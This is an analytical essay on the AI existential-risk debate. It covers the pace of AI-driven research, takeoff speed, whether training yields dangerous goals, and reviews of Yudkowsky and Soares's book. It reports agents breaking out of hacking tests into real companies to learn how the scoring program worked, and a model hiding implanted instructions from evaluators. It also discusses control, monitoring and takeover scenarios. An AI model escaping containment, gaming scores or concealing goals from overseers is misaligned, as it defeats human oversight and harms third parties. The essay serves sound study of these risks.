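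The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.9 from test scores, while alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. The scores also come from tasks that are easy to check, so they could reflect the narrow kind of acceleration.

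Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as normal. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But they needn't conflict with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

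The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that this would mean each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

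A doubling of pace could be the start of an explosion or a single gain from a very good tool. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, raised research productivity by 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15 per cent compounds to a fourfold gain and 9 per cent to a gain of 2.4 times. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also think the actual gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

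The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the loop much further from the threshold, estimating that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in its ability produced a smaller speed-up than the last, and further progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. Writing in September, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's findings have since weakened that point, at least for one company, but they do not address his argument about diminishing returns.

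Others expect the remaining obstacles to be overcome quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is like mathematics in that a model can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its researchers had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

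Extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the rest of the work as easily as it took over the first part. Some of the remaining work is quite unlike programming, such as The Economist's example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. The public evidence supports a real feedback loop at one leading company, but does not yet show that the loop would keep accelerating without more people and hardware.

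### Does intelligence bring power?

Even a very rapid intelligence explosion would at first change only what happens on a company's computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, and that important institutions adopt it slowly. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor at length in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

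Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Caution was often sensible. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They also point out that although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, people used it for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

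AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution having decided that they should. The group's own scenario depends only on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face the fewest obstacles because they can use a new model in their own research immediately. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any given moment on its main internal platform in August.

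The number of hours people spend using AI reflects its effect on the economy reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of AI's power, because an adviser can change an important decision in a few minutes. But a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion still makes the decision. Slow adoption probably protects people from an AI that would need to run hospitals or power stations to gain power over them, but it offers little protection against whatever an AI could do from inside the company that built it.

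Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, people can limit a machine's power however intelligent it is. They also doubt that AI could do much better than trained people at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason for them to be at human level. People might have thought political pundits were the best possible forecasters until the 1980s, when researchers began to identify superforecasters, and teams with better tools have since outperformed the superforecasters.

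A more familiar version of the objection is that clever people do not rule the world. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski says that even Einstein could not get an unwilling cat into its carrier. Heads of government are rarely the best thinkers in their countries, but they have allies, money, legal authority and luck. A brilliant physicist without these has to obey the law like anyone else.

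Risk proponents answer that AI should be compared with a whole country of fast, tireless experts with the same goal, rather than with Einstein, who was one man and needed sleep. Patel says that today's models work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher that never stopped could do about fifty times as much in a week as a person. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, who thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest advances in AI. A company might replace them with millions of copies of a model. Copies could also cooperate more easily than people do, and OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the Hugging Face break-in.

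But adding copies doesn't increase power in proportion. Anthropic's 30,000 agents have helped roughly double its pace, far less than one might expect from 30,000 extra researchers. Copies repeat one another's mistakes and have to share the same computers. They also may not all pursue the same goals.

A machine would still need people or robots to carry out its orders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, has offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred soldiers and overthrew an empire. They had better weapons, but smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped them. The precedent therefore shows that a small force can take power by exploiting divisions among its opponents, not that a cleverer side can beat everyone else alone. An AI could attempt the same by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. Cegłowski's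 cat example is a good objection to the idea that intelligence turns into power automatically, but a much weaker one to the idea that an AI could get power in the ways people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems by auditing them, monitoring them constantly and giving each one only the access it needs. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are valuable while AI is near human level but would fail against something far cleverer. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency needs secure computers but also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

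Anthropic, which again reports its own figures, says an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach people. This may be an efficient way to find the worst cases, but people see only what the software has selected.

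### Would a gradual path be safer?

A gradual takeoff should give people more warning and let them study each system before building the next, as Goertzel hoped to do. They could also test remedies while the machines are too weak to resist, and pass laws in response to actual accidents. This is the main reason to hope that Christiano is right. But gradual progress can still be fast. AI Futures Project also expects progress without sudden jumps, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

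Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that the distinction matters much. He argues that steady progress will soon make AI superhuman in most fields, and that halving the pace might only delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037. He seems too quick to dismiss those five years. If people used the time well, it could allow several more rounds of safety research and at least one change of government in most democracies.

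The events of 2026 are not very encouraging. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while his company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The warning reached the public because Anthropic let outsiders review its risk report, but it came months late and without most of the evidence,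 and nobody was obliged to act on it.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to relying on corrections. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people have to make a dangerously capable AI safe on the "first critical try". This point is also central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone or permanently takes away human control.

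Earlier tests may not help enough, because developers run them while the system is too weak to overpower people. Even if developers take smaller steps, some system could eventually become the first able to defy people successfully. Similarly, an army might obey a government for decades while any coup would fail, and that record would be little evidence of what its generals would do once a coup could succeed.

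The argument assumes that a single system waits for a single decisive moment. If several companies have AIs of similar strength, the others might help contain the first one that tries to seize control, and its failure would be a very clear warning. Weaker systems can also break rules when they wrongly think they will succeed, as criminals do. The case for a decisive first failure is therefore strongest if one system gets far ahead, a possibility Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

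A gradual path also gives developers more chances to fail. If they release 20 generations of AI and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the total risk is about 18 per cent. A single large jump with a 10 per cent risk would be safer. A gradual path reduces the danger only if people learn enough at each step to make the next one much less risky.

People might also lose control without any dramatic failure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a scenario in which people give more and more decisions to systems that are good at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or reported satisfaction. The targets gradually diverge from what people want, but by then the economy depends on the systems and nobody understands them well enough to change course.

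*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That reason weakens if machines can do the work, supply the revenue and fight the wars, even when every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Competition makes it difficult to stop replacing people with machines, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear the same about its rivals.

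Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many rich countries they own a large share of the wealth and politicians are afraid to upset them. Legal rights and votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But younger people run the institutions that pensioners live under, and they expect to grow old themselves. No one has seen whether the protection would survive if machines ran the institutions. The argument also includes no estimate of how long the change would take. Early warnings would be less useful here than against a rogue machine, because each transfer of control would probably look like an improvement to the person making it.

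## Would a highly capable AI have dangerous goals?

A machine able to overpower people would be dangerous only if it had a reason to do so or if somebody ordered it to. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals developers will produce in their systems. That depends on what training does, and people who agree on much else in this debate disagree about its effects.

### Does a capable system have to be single-minded?

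Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed what she saw as gaps in the standard argument, while allowing that someone might be able to fill them. One gap concerns the word "goal". In the alarming version of the argument, an AI with a goal is a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if energy is scarce and each needs it to finish, they would compete for it.

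No real system can work like this, because nobody could compute the best of all possible actions. Grace therefore calls every real system, people included, a "pseudo-agent", meaning that it pushes towards some result in many situations but doesn't take every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A machine at the other extreme would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. In between, Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. It would do the job without looking for strange new methods, and nothing in its design would make it more single-minded over time.

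Grace thinks customers might prefer something closer to the robot. They want a machine that can work out the steps for itself without using methods that horrify them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as hard to control as risk proponents say, companies have a selfish reason to avoid building them. She concedes that companies would probably still go further towards maximisers than is good for society, since some of the side effects would fall on other people.

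Proponents also think a capable system would make itself more consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples could pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with, so a system with circular preferences has a reason to fix them. Grace answers that it might try and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She suspects such failures are rarer than successes. More broadly, she objects that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how consistent a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

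MIRI relies on a looser idea of a goal. To finish a long project in an unpredictable world, a system has to anticipate obstacles, find ways round them and keep going. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game. It changes its tactics whenever the opponent interferes and always plays to win, though it has no feelings about chess. Early chatbots did not seem to pursue goals and were also bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI's researchers thought the two were connected.

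Events since 2022 favour MIRI on this point. In one of Grace's sketches of a safe future, most customers want systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours, and these agents have become more persistent as they have become more capable. Some sceptics reply that a language model can't want anything because it has nothing to lose. An animal dies if its temperature or blood sugar goes too far out of range, they argue, whereas a chatbot isn't harmed by its mistakes. They may be right about wanting, but a system can pursue a goal effectively with nothing to lose, as the chess program Stockfish does when it beats the best human players.

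However, the argument requires more than persistence at a task. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to gather resources and invest in getting better at chess. Similarly, an AI whose goal ends with its task has little use for lasting power. Longer-term goals are more dangerous, and customers are likely to ask AIs to pursue increasingly long-term ones.

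### How close to human values is close enough?

Grace also doubts that an AI's values would have to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us expect to live in a future that other people have shaped. If a machine's values fell within the human range, the result should be no worse on average than leaving the future to another person. Even people with bad values mostly behave well because laws and neighbours give them reasons to, although Grace admits that such incentives would probably work less well on something more capable. On this view, the danger depends on how far from human values training would leave a machine and how far is too far, and nobody knows the answer to either.

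Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If someone described everything people care about except boredom, a machine following the description might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that people leave out whole components when they write down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but that a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. Almost all the computer-generated faces she looked at had the usual features, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks that if an AI could learn her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

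Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace point by point and argued that the gap between human values and an AI's could be larger than people usually acknowledge. A weakness in the comparison with faces supports their argument. A face generator only has to produce typical faces, but a powerful planner would search for the options its learned values score most highly, and those may be options that the values score wrongly. When researchers searched for images that an image-recognition network would score very highly, some of the results looked like static to a person, even though the network was accurate on ordinary photographs. An AI could similarly judge ordinary choices well but badly misjudge the extreme options that only a superintelligence would consider.

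Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could be almost anything. So her argument is reassuring only if training is unlikely to produce such a system.

### How much control does training give?

MIRI divides the problem into choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue (outer alignment) and getting that goal into the system (inner alignment). Its researchers consider inner alignment more basic. They say developers can't yet cause a disaster by choosing a goal carelessly, because they have no way to make the system adopt the goal they choose.

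AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued the opposite in the 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. A profile of Pope in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* puts his estimate for "pure AI doom" lower.

Pope and Belrose expect developers to get better results with AI than parents and teachers get with children, because developers have better tools. Parents and teachers can reward a child, punish a child or set an example, but they can't adjust the connections in the child's brain. Most children still turn out reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network and choose everything it learns from. They can also test it in a vast number of situations and restore it to its original state after each one.

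They also think human values are easy to learn. Nearly everyone in a society understands its basic values, and children pick them up within a few years, so the values can't be very complicated. An AI should therefore learn them long before it can take over the world, and each generation of well-behaved systems could help people control the next.

Soares objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding what they do. Pope replied that this missed the point, because developers can adjust parameters to reduce errors even if they don't know how the network works inside. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) suggested two facts that both sides could accept. The first is that developers can change every parameter of a language model, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain,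 let alone a person's. The second is that explaining why a model answered "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, whereas an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it tends to pitch left in thin air.

Pope is right that training works without understanding, and the success of language models is evidence of how well it works. But training moves the model towards whatever the developers measure. They measure the model's behavior, and several different goals could produce the same behavior.

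Suppose one model wants to help people, and another wants something else but gives the same helpful answers because it expects the developers to change it if it behaves badly. If their answers match on every training example, their errors match too, so the training program can't use the errors to favor the honest model. Even if the second model understands human values perfectly, it still doesn't share them, just as a con artist can understand exactly what his victims want without caring about them. MIRI makes the same point about ethics tests, which a system can pass without having the values it describes.

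Pope and Belrose answer that if part of a network is used to plan a murder, training could improve the model's performance by turning that part to something useful, so the plot should disappear. This is plausible if plotting takes a lot of the network's capacity, but less convincing if the model only has to store something like "behave well until nobody can stop you", which might take very little.

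Counting the goals that would produce good behaviour in training isn't enough to predict which one a model will have. Some proponents argue that because there are countless such goals and few are the intended one, a trained model will almost certainly have the wrong goal. But training finds some solutions much more easily than others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, for example, and most of them swing wildly between the points, yet neural networks often make sensible predictions there. Pope believes that this bias favours short routes from question to answer, and a model that first consults a hidden goal and then works out what its developers want to hear is taking a longer route. His argument is a reason to expect honest models, but nobody has shown that it holds for systems much more capable than today's.

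Byrnes has two larger objections. He expects future AI to learn continually, as a brain does, so each experiment would change the system being tested. He adds that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose says her argument doesn't require future AI to resemble a language model, only that developers can adjust it directly. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because somebody would fail to use it. He expects people to build machines that strongly want something in order to win a war, make money or just see what happens. He does not think anyone could weigh all this carefully and still end up at 1 per cent.

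### Evolution and upbringing

Risk proponents cite evolution, the one real example of a process that produced general intelligence. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care about that for its own sake. They want sugar, sex and status, which used to lead to more surviving children, and when technology allowed it, they invented junk food and contraception. MIRI expects that an AI system will similarly learn to want things that went along with good scores in training. Once the system has new options, pursuing those things could stop producing what its developers intended.

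*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops this comparison with stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest story, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with it delightedly all day. In the next, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and builds them. Later versions of Mink want to receive meaningless strings of text, or to have angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted the last of these goals from the original target, just as nobody who knew only that evolution favours reproduction would have predicted celibate monks. The stories show how far a goal could drift, but they can't show how likely this is.

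Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected that evolution and AI training work very differently. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behaviour fails to keep up.) Each generation of animals takes many billions of small learning steps, and almost all of this learning is lost when they die. Evolution then slightly changes the mix of genes. Unlike AI developers, it never adjusts what an individual has learned.

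A reader's comment on *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises another of Pope's arguments. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for wanting it. But human values appear throughout a language model's training data, so a developer can reward the model for acting on a concept it already has.

Pope's essay on evolution won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. But *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* noted that the essay argues only that comparing AI development to evolution supports neither side. If he is right, risk proponents lose one of their best-known reasons for expecting an AI to have bad goals, but that isn't a reason to expect good ones.

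The sceptics' own comparison, with bringing up children, has a similar weakness. Byrnes thinks children become kind largely because of innate drives produced by evolution, and that parents get too much of the credit. He guesses that the important drives would fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines would be, so nobody can build the drives into a machine. Language models do learn from an enormous record of how people behave, and one of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether this can replace innate drives.

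### Would a cleverer machine be a better one?

Some sceptics expect intelligence itself to correct bad goals. They take the idea from the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Any mind that can do this can in principle explain anything that has an explanation, and Deutsch's followers see no reason to exclude morality. They point out that slavery ended and ordinary people won the vote during the same few centuries in which modern science took off. They conclude that a true general intelligence would be a person in the full sense, and would become better than us at finding moral mistakes as well as scientific ones. They can hardly conceive of a mind that mastered physics but couldn't see what was wrong with murder, and they think locking up a general intelligence would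 be the surest way to make it an enemy.

Human history counts against this argument. One writer who rejects the orthogonality thesis on Deutsch's grounds accepts that people have bred and killed about 2 trillion animals since factory farming began, most of them after science had transformed the world. Even if an AI eventually became good, it could do terrible damage first. Much of our moral progress also came from victims who could complain, organise and fight back, and a machine with power over everyone would have less need to listen to them.

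The argument also assumes that a mind that discovers a moral truth will care about it. But people often do things they know are wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone could be fully convinced that an act is wrong and have no motivation at all to avoid it. If that is possible for a person, it is hard to rule out for a machine.

The largest gap in the argument is that it covers only persons. Deutsch's followers usually insist that language models are not persons of this kind and that making them bigger won't change that. If they are right, the promise of moral progress doesn't apply to language models, however capable they become. A program could be far better than any human at breaking into computers without ever asking a moral question.

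### How rationalists reviewed the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI built with anything like present methods would end up with alien goals and kill everyone. Many rationalist reviewers recommended the book without fully believing its argument.

In *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did "a remarkably good job" on how AI could end up with the wrong goals, though he wondered whether that was the step most people doubt. He found one chapter dated because it answers people who once said nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet. He described himself as a boring moderate with a p(doom) below 25 per cent, and guessed that MIRI's was between 95 and 99 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz was warmer, and called his own review "highly positive" in *More Reactions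 to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience and the last part was pretty bad. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he disagreed mainly about what happens before superintelligence. He thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk before then, and that most effort should go into using them.

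Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) was much harsher, although she is a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself. The book treats it as evidence of danger that developers "grow" neural networks instead of designing them. But Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand and reached the same conclusion. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". If the book's authors would have believed the thesis either way, the fact that AIs are grown supports it less than the book suggests, although a conclusion can be true for more than one reason.

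Collier also argues that growing an AI from human writing could make it less alien. When chatbots have harmed people, the causes have often been easy to understand, such as flattery that keeps users coming back. The book's example of strange behaviour is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that such open hostility had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. She agrees with MIRI that the techniques that reduced it may not work on much more capable systems, but she objects that the book uses the old failure as evidence without mentioning the fix.

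She also objects that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction, although she thinks its claim of near-certain doom depends on fast takeoff. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't require it. If progress is continuous, though, developers get more of the early opportunities that Shlegeris is counting on.

### Will present methods be enough?

After the book came out, people who work on AI risk argued largely about whether success with today's systems would carry over to stronger ones. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also criticised the book. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argued that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all the claims needed for a race to superintelligence to end well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered in the comments that the book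 does not argue for a 10 per cent chance. He said he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10 per cent and also thought a global moratorium was the only way to reduce it. He preferred to try many approaches at once and thought the book came closer to relying on one.

MacAskill is right that these are different claims. A 10 per cent chance of ruin may justify a lot of work on safety, but it doesn't automatically justify everything MIRI wants to do.

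Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took a middle position in November 2025. He thought most current language models were fairly well aligned. He expected the hard part of alignment to come later, when people must supervise systems more capable than themselves and developers train models on long tasks in which gaining power would help the models succeed.

One proposal for that stage is the chain Pope and Belrose described, in which each generation of AI helps people control the next. Critics say that no weak system could do enough of the difficult thinking needed to align a superintelligence, and that any system strong enough to do it would itself need to be aligned first. This objection is serious if the whole job depends on a single brilliant insight, but less so if many modest systems can each do a piece of the work that people can check.

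People also disagree about whether humans can keep up with AI. Jenner and Treutlein argued that even if slightly superhuman AIs found it better to cooperate with society, some later system would be capable enough to take over alone. A commenter replied that the ability needed to take over will keep rising, since people will gain experience and can use other AIs to keep each one in check. Both could be right for a while. The outcome depends on whether the strongest system's ability grows faster than the strength of the society around it, including other AIs.

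MIRI expects the defences to fail. Its researchers say that training corrects a model's outward behaviour without instilling the intended goal. They also warn that rejecting models whose reasoning looks dangerous may leave developers with models whose dangerous reasoning is harder to detect.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a hacking test. METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, so the intrusion may support the book's argument less than it first appears to.

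A risk proponent can argue that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it because it would help them achieve another goal, one as trivial as a test result. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. On this view, a more capable system with a more ambitious goal could do far more harm without hating anyone.

A sceptic can answer that developers gave the agents that hacked a score to pursue and an environment they could escape. A student who badly wants to pass an exam may also be tempted to find out how the examiners mark it. METR's finding suggests that the agents were focused on the test itself, and it gives no sign that they had a plan beyond it.

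The sceptic better explains the agents' goals, but the incident still counts against some of the more reassuring predictions. Grace describes one possible safe future in which AI systems make plans but rarely do anything shocking, and these agents did something shocking in pursuit of an ordinary task. The incident is harder to use against Pope and Belrose, who could say that training had worked, since it had produced agents that cared about scores. Their critics would reply that producing such agents is the problem with training on scores.

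At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Proponents can reasonably ask how a company that can't close off a test would contain a superintelligence. They can also point out that the organisations were breached whatever the models were trying to do. Sceptics blame human error. The developers had set models to attack computers and left real ones within reach, which better engineering should prevent. Because the misconfiguration explains so much, the breaches are weak evidence about the models' goals. They would be stronger evidence if the models had clear signs that the targets were real and carried on.

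An encouraging result came in August 2026, when researchers reported that AI systems working as automated alignment researchers had mitigated all ten target alignment failures. Sceptics can take this as evidence that misbehaviour can be corrected, and that AI may speed up safety research along with everything else. It also lends some support to the idea of using each generation of AI to control the next.

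Proponents will point out that "mitigated" does not mean "eliminated", and that somebody had to know about the ten failures to choose them. A model that successfully hid its goal would not be on the list. Ten is also a small sample. Even if it were a fair one, a method that worked on 90 per cent of failures would succeed on all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). The result is good news about problems that people can identify and measure, which are also the problems Pope and MIRI disagree about least.

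### How to tell a bad goal from a bad test

A single break-in has at least three possible explanations. The developers may have specified the task badly, so that an attack was a good way to score. They may have contained the system poorly. Or the system may have a lasting goal of its own that it would also pursue under other instructions. Investigators can try to tell these apart by repeating the test and changing one thing at a time.

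| Change | If the task was the problem | If the system has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly forbid attacks on outside systems, and give no credit for them | The attacks mostly stop | The attacks continue, or stop only while someone is watching |
| Tell the system exactly how the scoring works | It loses interest in the scorer | It finds another reason to get out |
| Give it unrelated work, such as bookkeeping | It does the bookkeeping | It seeks the same access or resources as before |
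| Make the unauthorised action lower its score | It avoids the action | It sometimes accepts the lower score |

Better containment would stop an attack under either explanation, so its success alone can't show which one is right. A weak barrier explains why an attempt succeeded, but not why the system made it. If agents keep looking for a new way out after the developers close the old one, something besides the weak barrier is causing the attempts.

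The last two rows of the table are the most informative. A sceptic can say that an agent that breaks rules to raise its score is doing what training rewarded. It would be much harder for the sceptic to explain an agent that repeatedly gives up some of its score to get the same thing across otherwise unrelated tasks.

These tests are less reliable on a system that can tell it is being tested. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them when people evaluated it and worked out, not very competently, when to lie to improve its chances of release. The experiment shows that a model can do well on a test while having a hidden goal, but not that training creates such goals by accident, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

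Reading a goal directly from the network would be more reliable, but researchers can do this only in a limited way. Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that researchers were making progress but that it would be ridiculous to claim they were on top of the problem. For now, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, and the difference grows as systems get better at recognising tests. If a system fails because of a bad task, developers can rewrite the task before the next run, but if it has a lasting goal, new instructions may change only how it behaves while it expects someone to check.

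## How should a non-expert judge arguments they cannot check?

Even the people who build AI systems can't reliably read a system's goals from its network, so a reader without technical training has little hope of settling the dispute by inspecting the evidence. Even Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought and ended up needing several months of reading and conversation (*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, 2023). Most people will never spend that long. When they hear a clever case for doom and can't find a mistake in it, they don't know whether there is no mistake or they missed it.

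### When it is reasonable not to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought anyone who hears a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander suspected that most people are better off without this skill.

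When Alexander was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the claim that Venus had once been a comet that passed close to the Earth. He found Velikovsky completely convincing, then the rebuttal, then the reply to the rebuttal. Other amateur historians persuaded him of stories that contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so his feeling of being convinced was poor evidence that an argument was true. He stopped judging such arguments and accepted what professional archaeologists believed. His response resembles what psychologists call "learned helplessness", in which an animal has failed to escape so often that it stops trying.

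Bayes' theorem shows why it can be sensible to doubt a theory even after hearing a convincing argument for it. Suppose someone gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance before hearing the case for it. If they find 90 per cent of true theories convincing but also 60 per cent of false ones, being convinced should raise their estimate only to about 1.5 per cent. If false theories fooled them just 5 per cent of the time, it should rise to about 15 per cent. Listeners should therefore respond differently to the same argument, depending on how well they can tell true theories from false ones.

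Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects. He deferred to archaeologists only because he knew little about their subject and false arguments there were notoriously persuasive. People worried about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could also rely on experts. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists agreed that it was safe, and they could explain to a layperson that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Nobody can offer that kind of reassurance about superintelligence. Karnofsky looked for an academic field with the relevant expertise and concluded that none existed.

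Learned helplessness also applies to both sides. A reader who can't find the flaw in Yudkowsky's case for doom probably couldn't find one in Pope's case for optimism. If they should accept neither argument, they keep their original estimate, and someone who has never thought about the subject has no special reason to start with an estimate near zero.

The policy can also lead people to reject strange arguments that are correct. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A sensible layperson would have wrongly sided with Rutherford, who knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anybody.

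### Who makes the case, and who stays to hear it

The arguments a newcomer meets may not be a fair sample. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with ties to effective altruism, argued in a 2023 essay about his own scepticism that people have put far more effort into building the case for AI risk than into attacking it. In his view, people who find the case convincing join the community, while the rest usually drift away without writing down why.

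Suppose 100 people look into the argument and it convinces 10 of them. If those 10 stay and the other 90 leave, a newcomer will find that nearly everyone who knows the argument well believes it. The newcomer would see the same thing if the argument were false but good enough to convince one person in ten.

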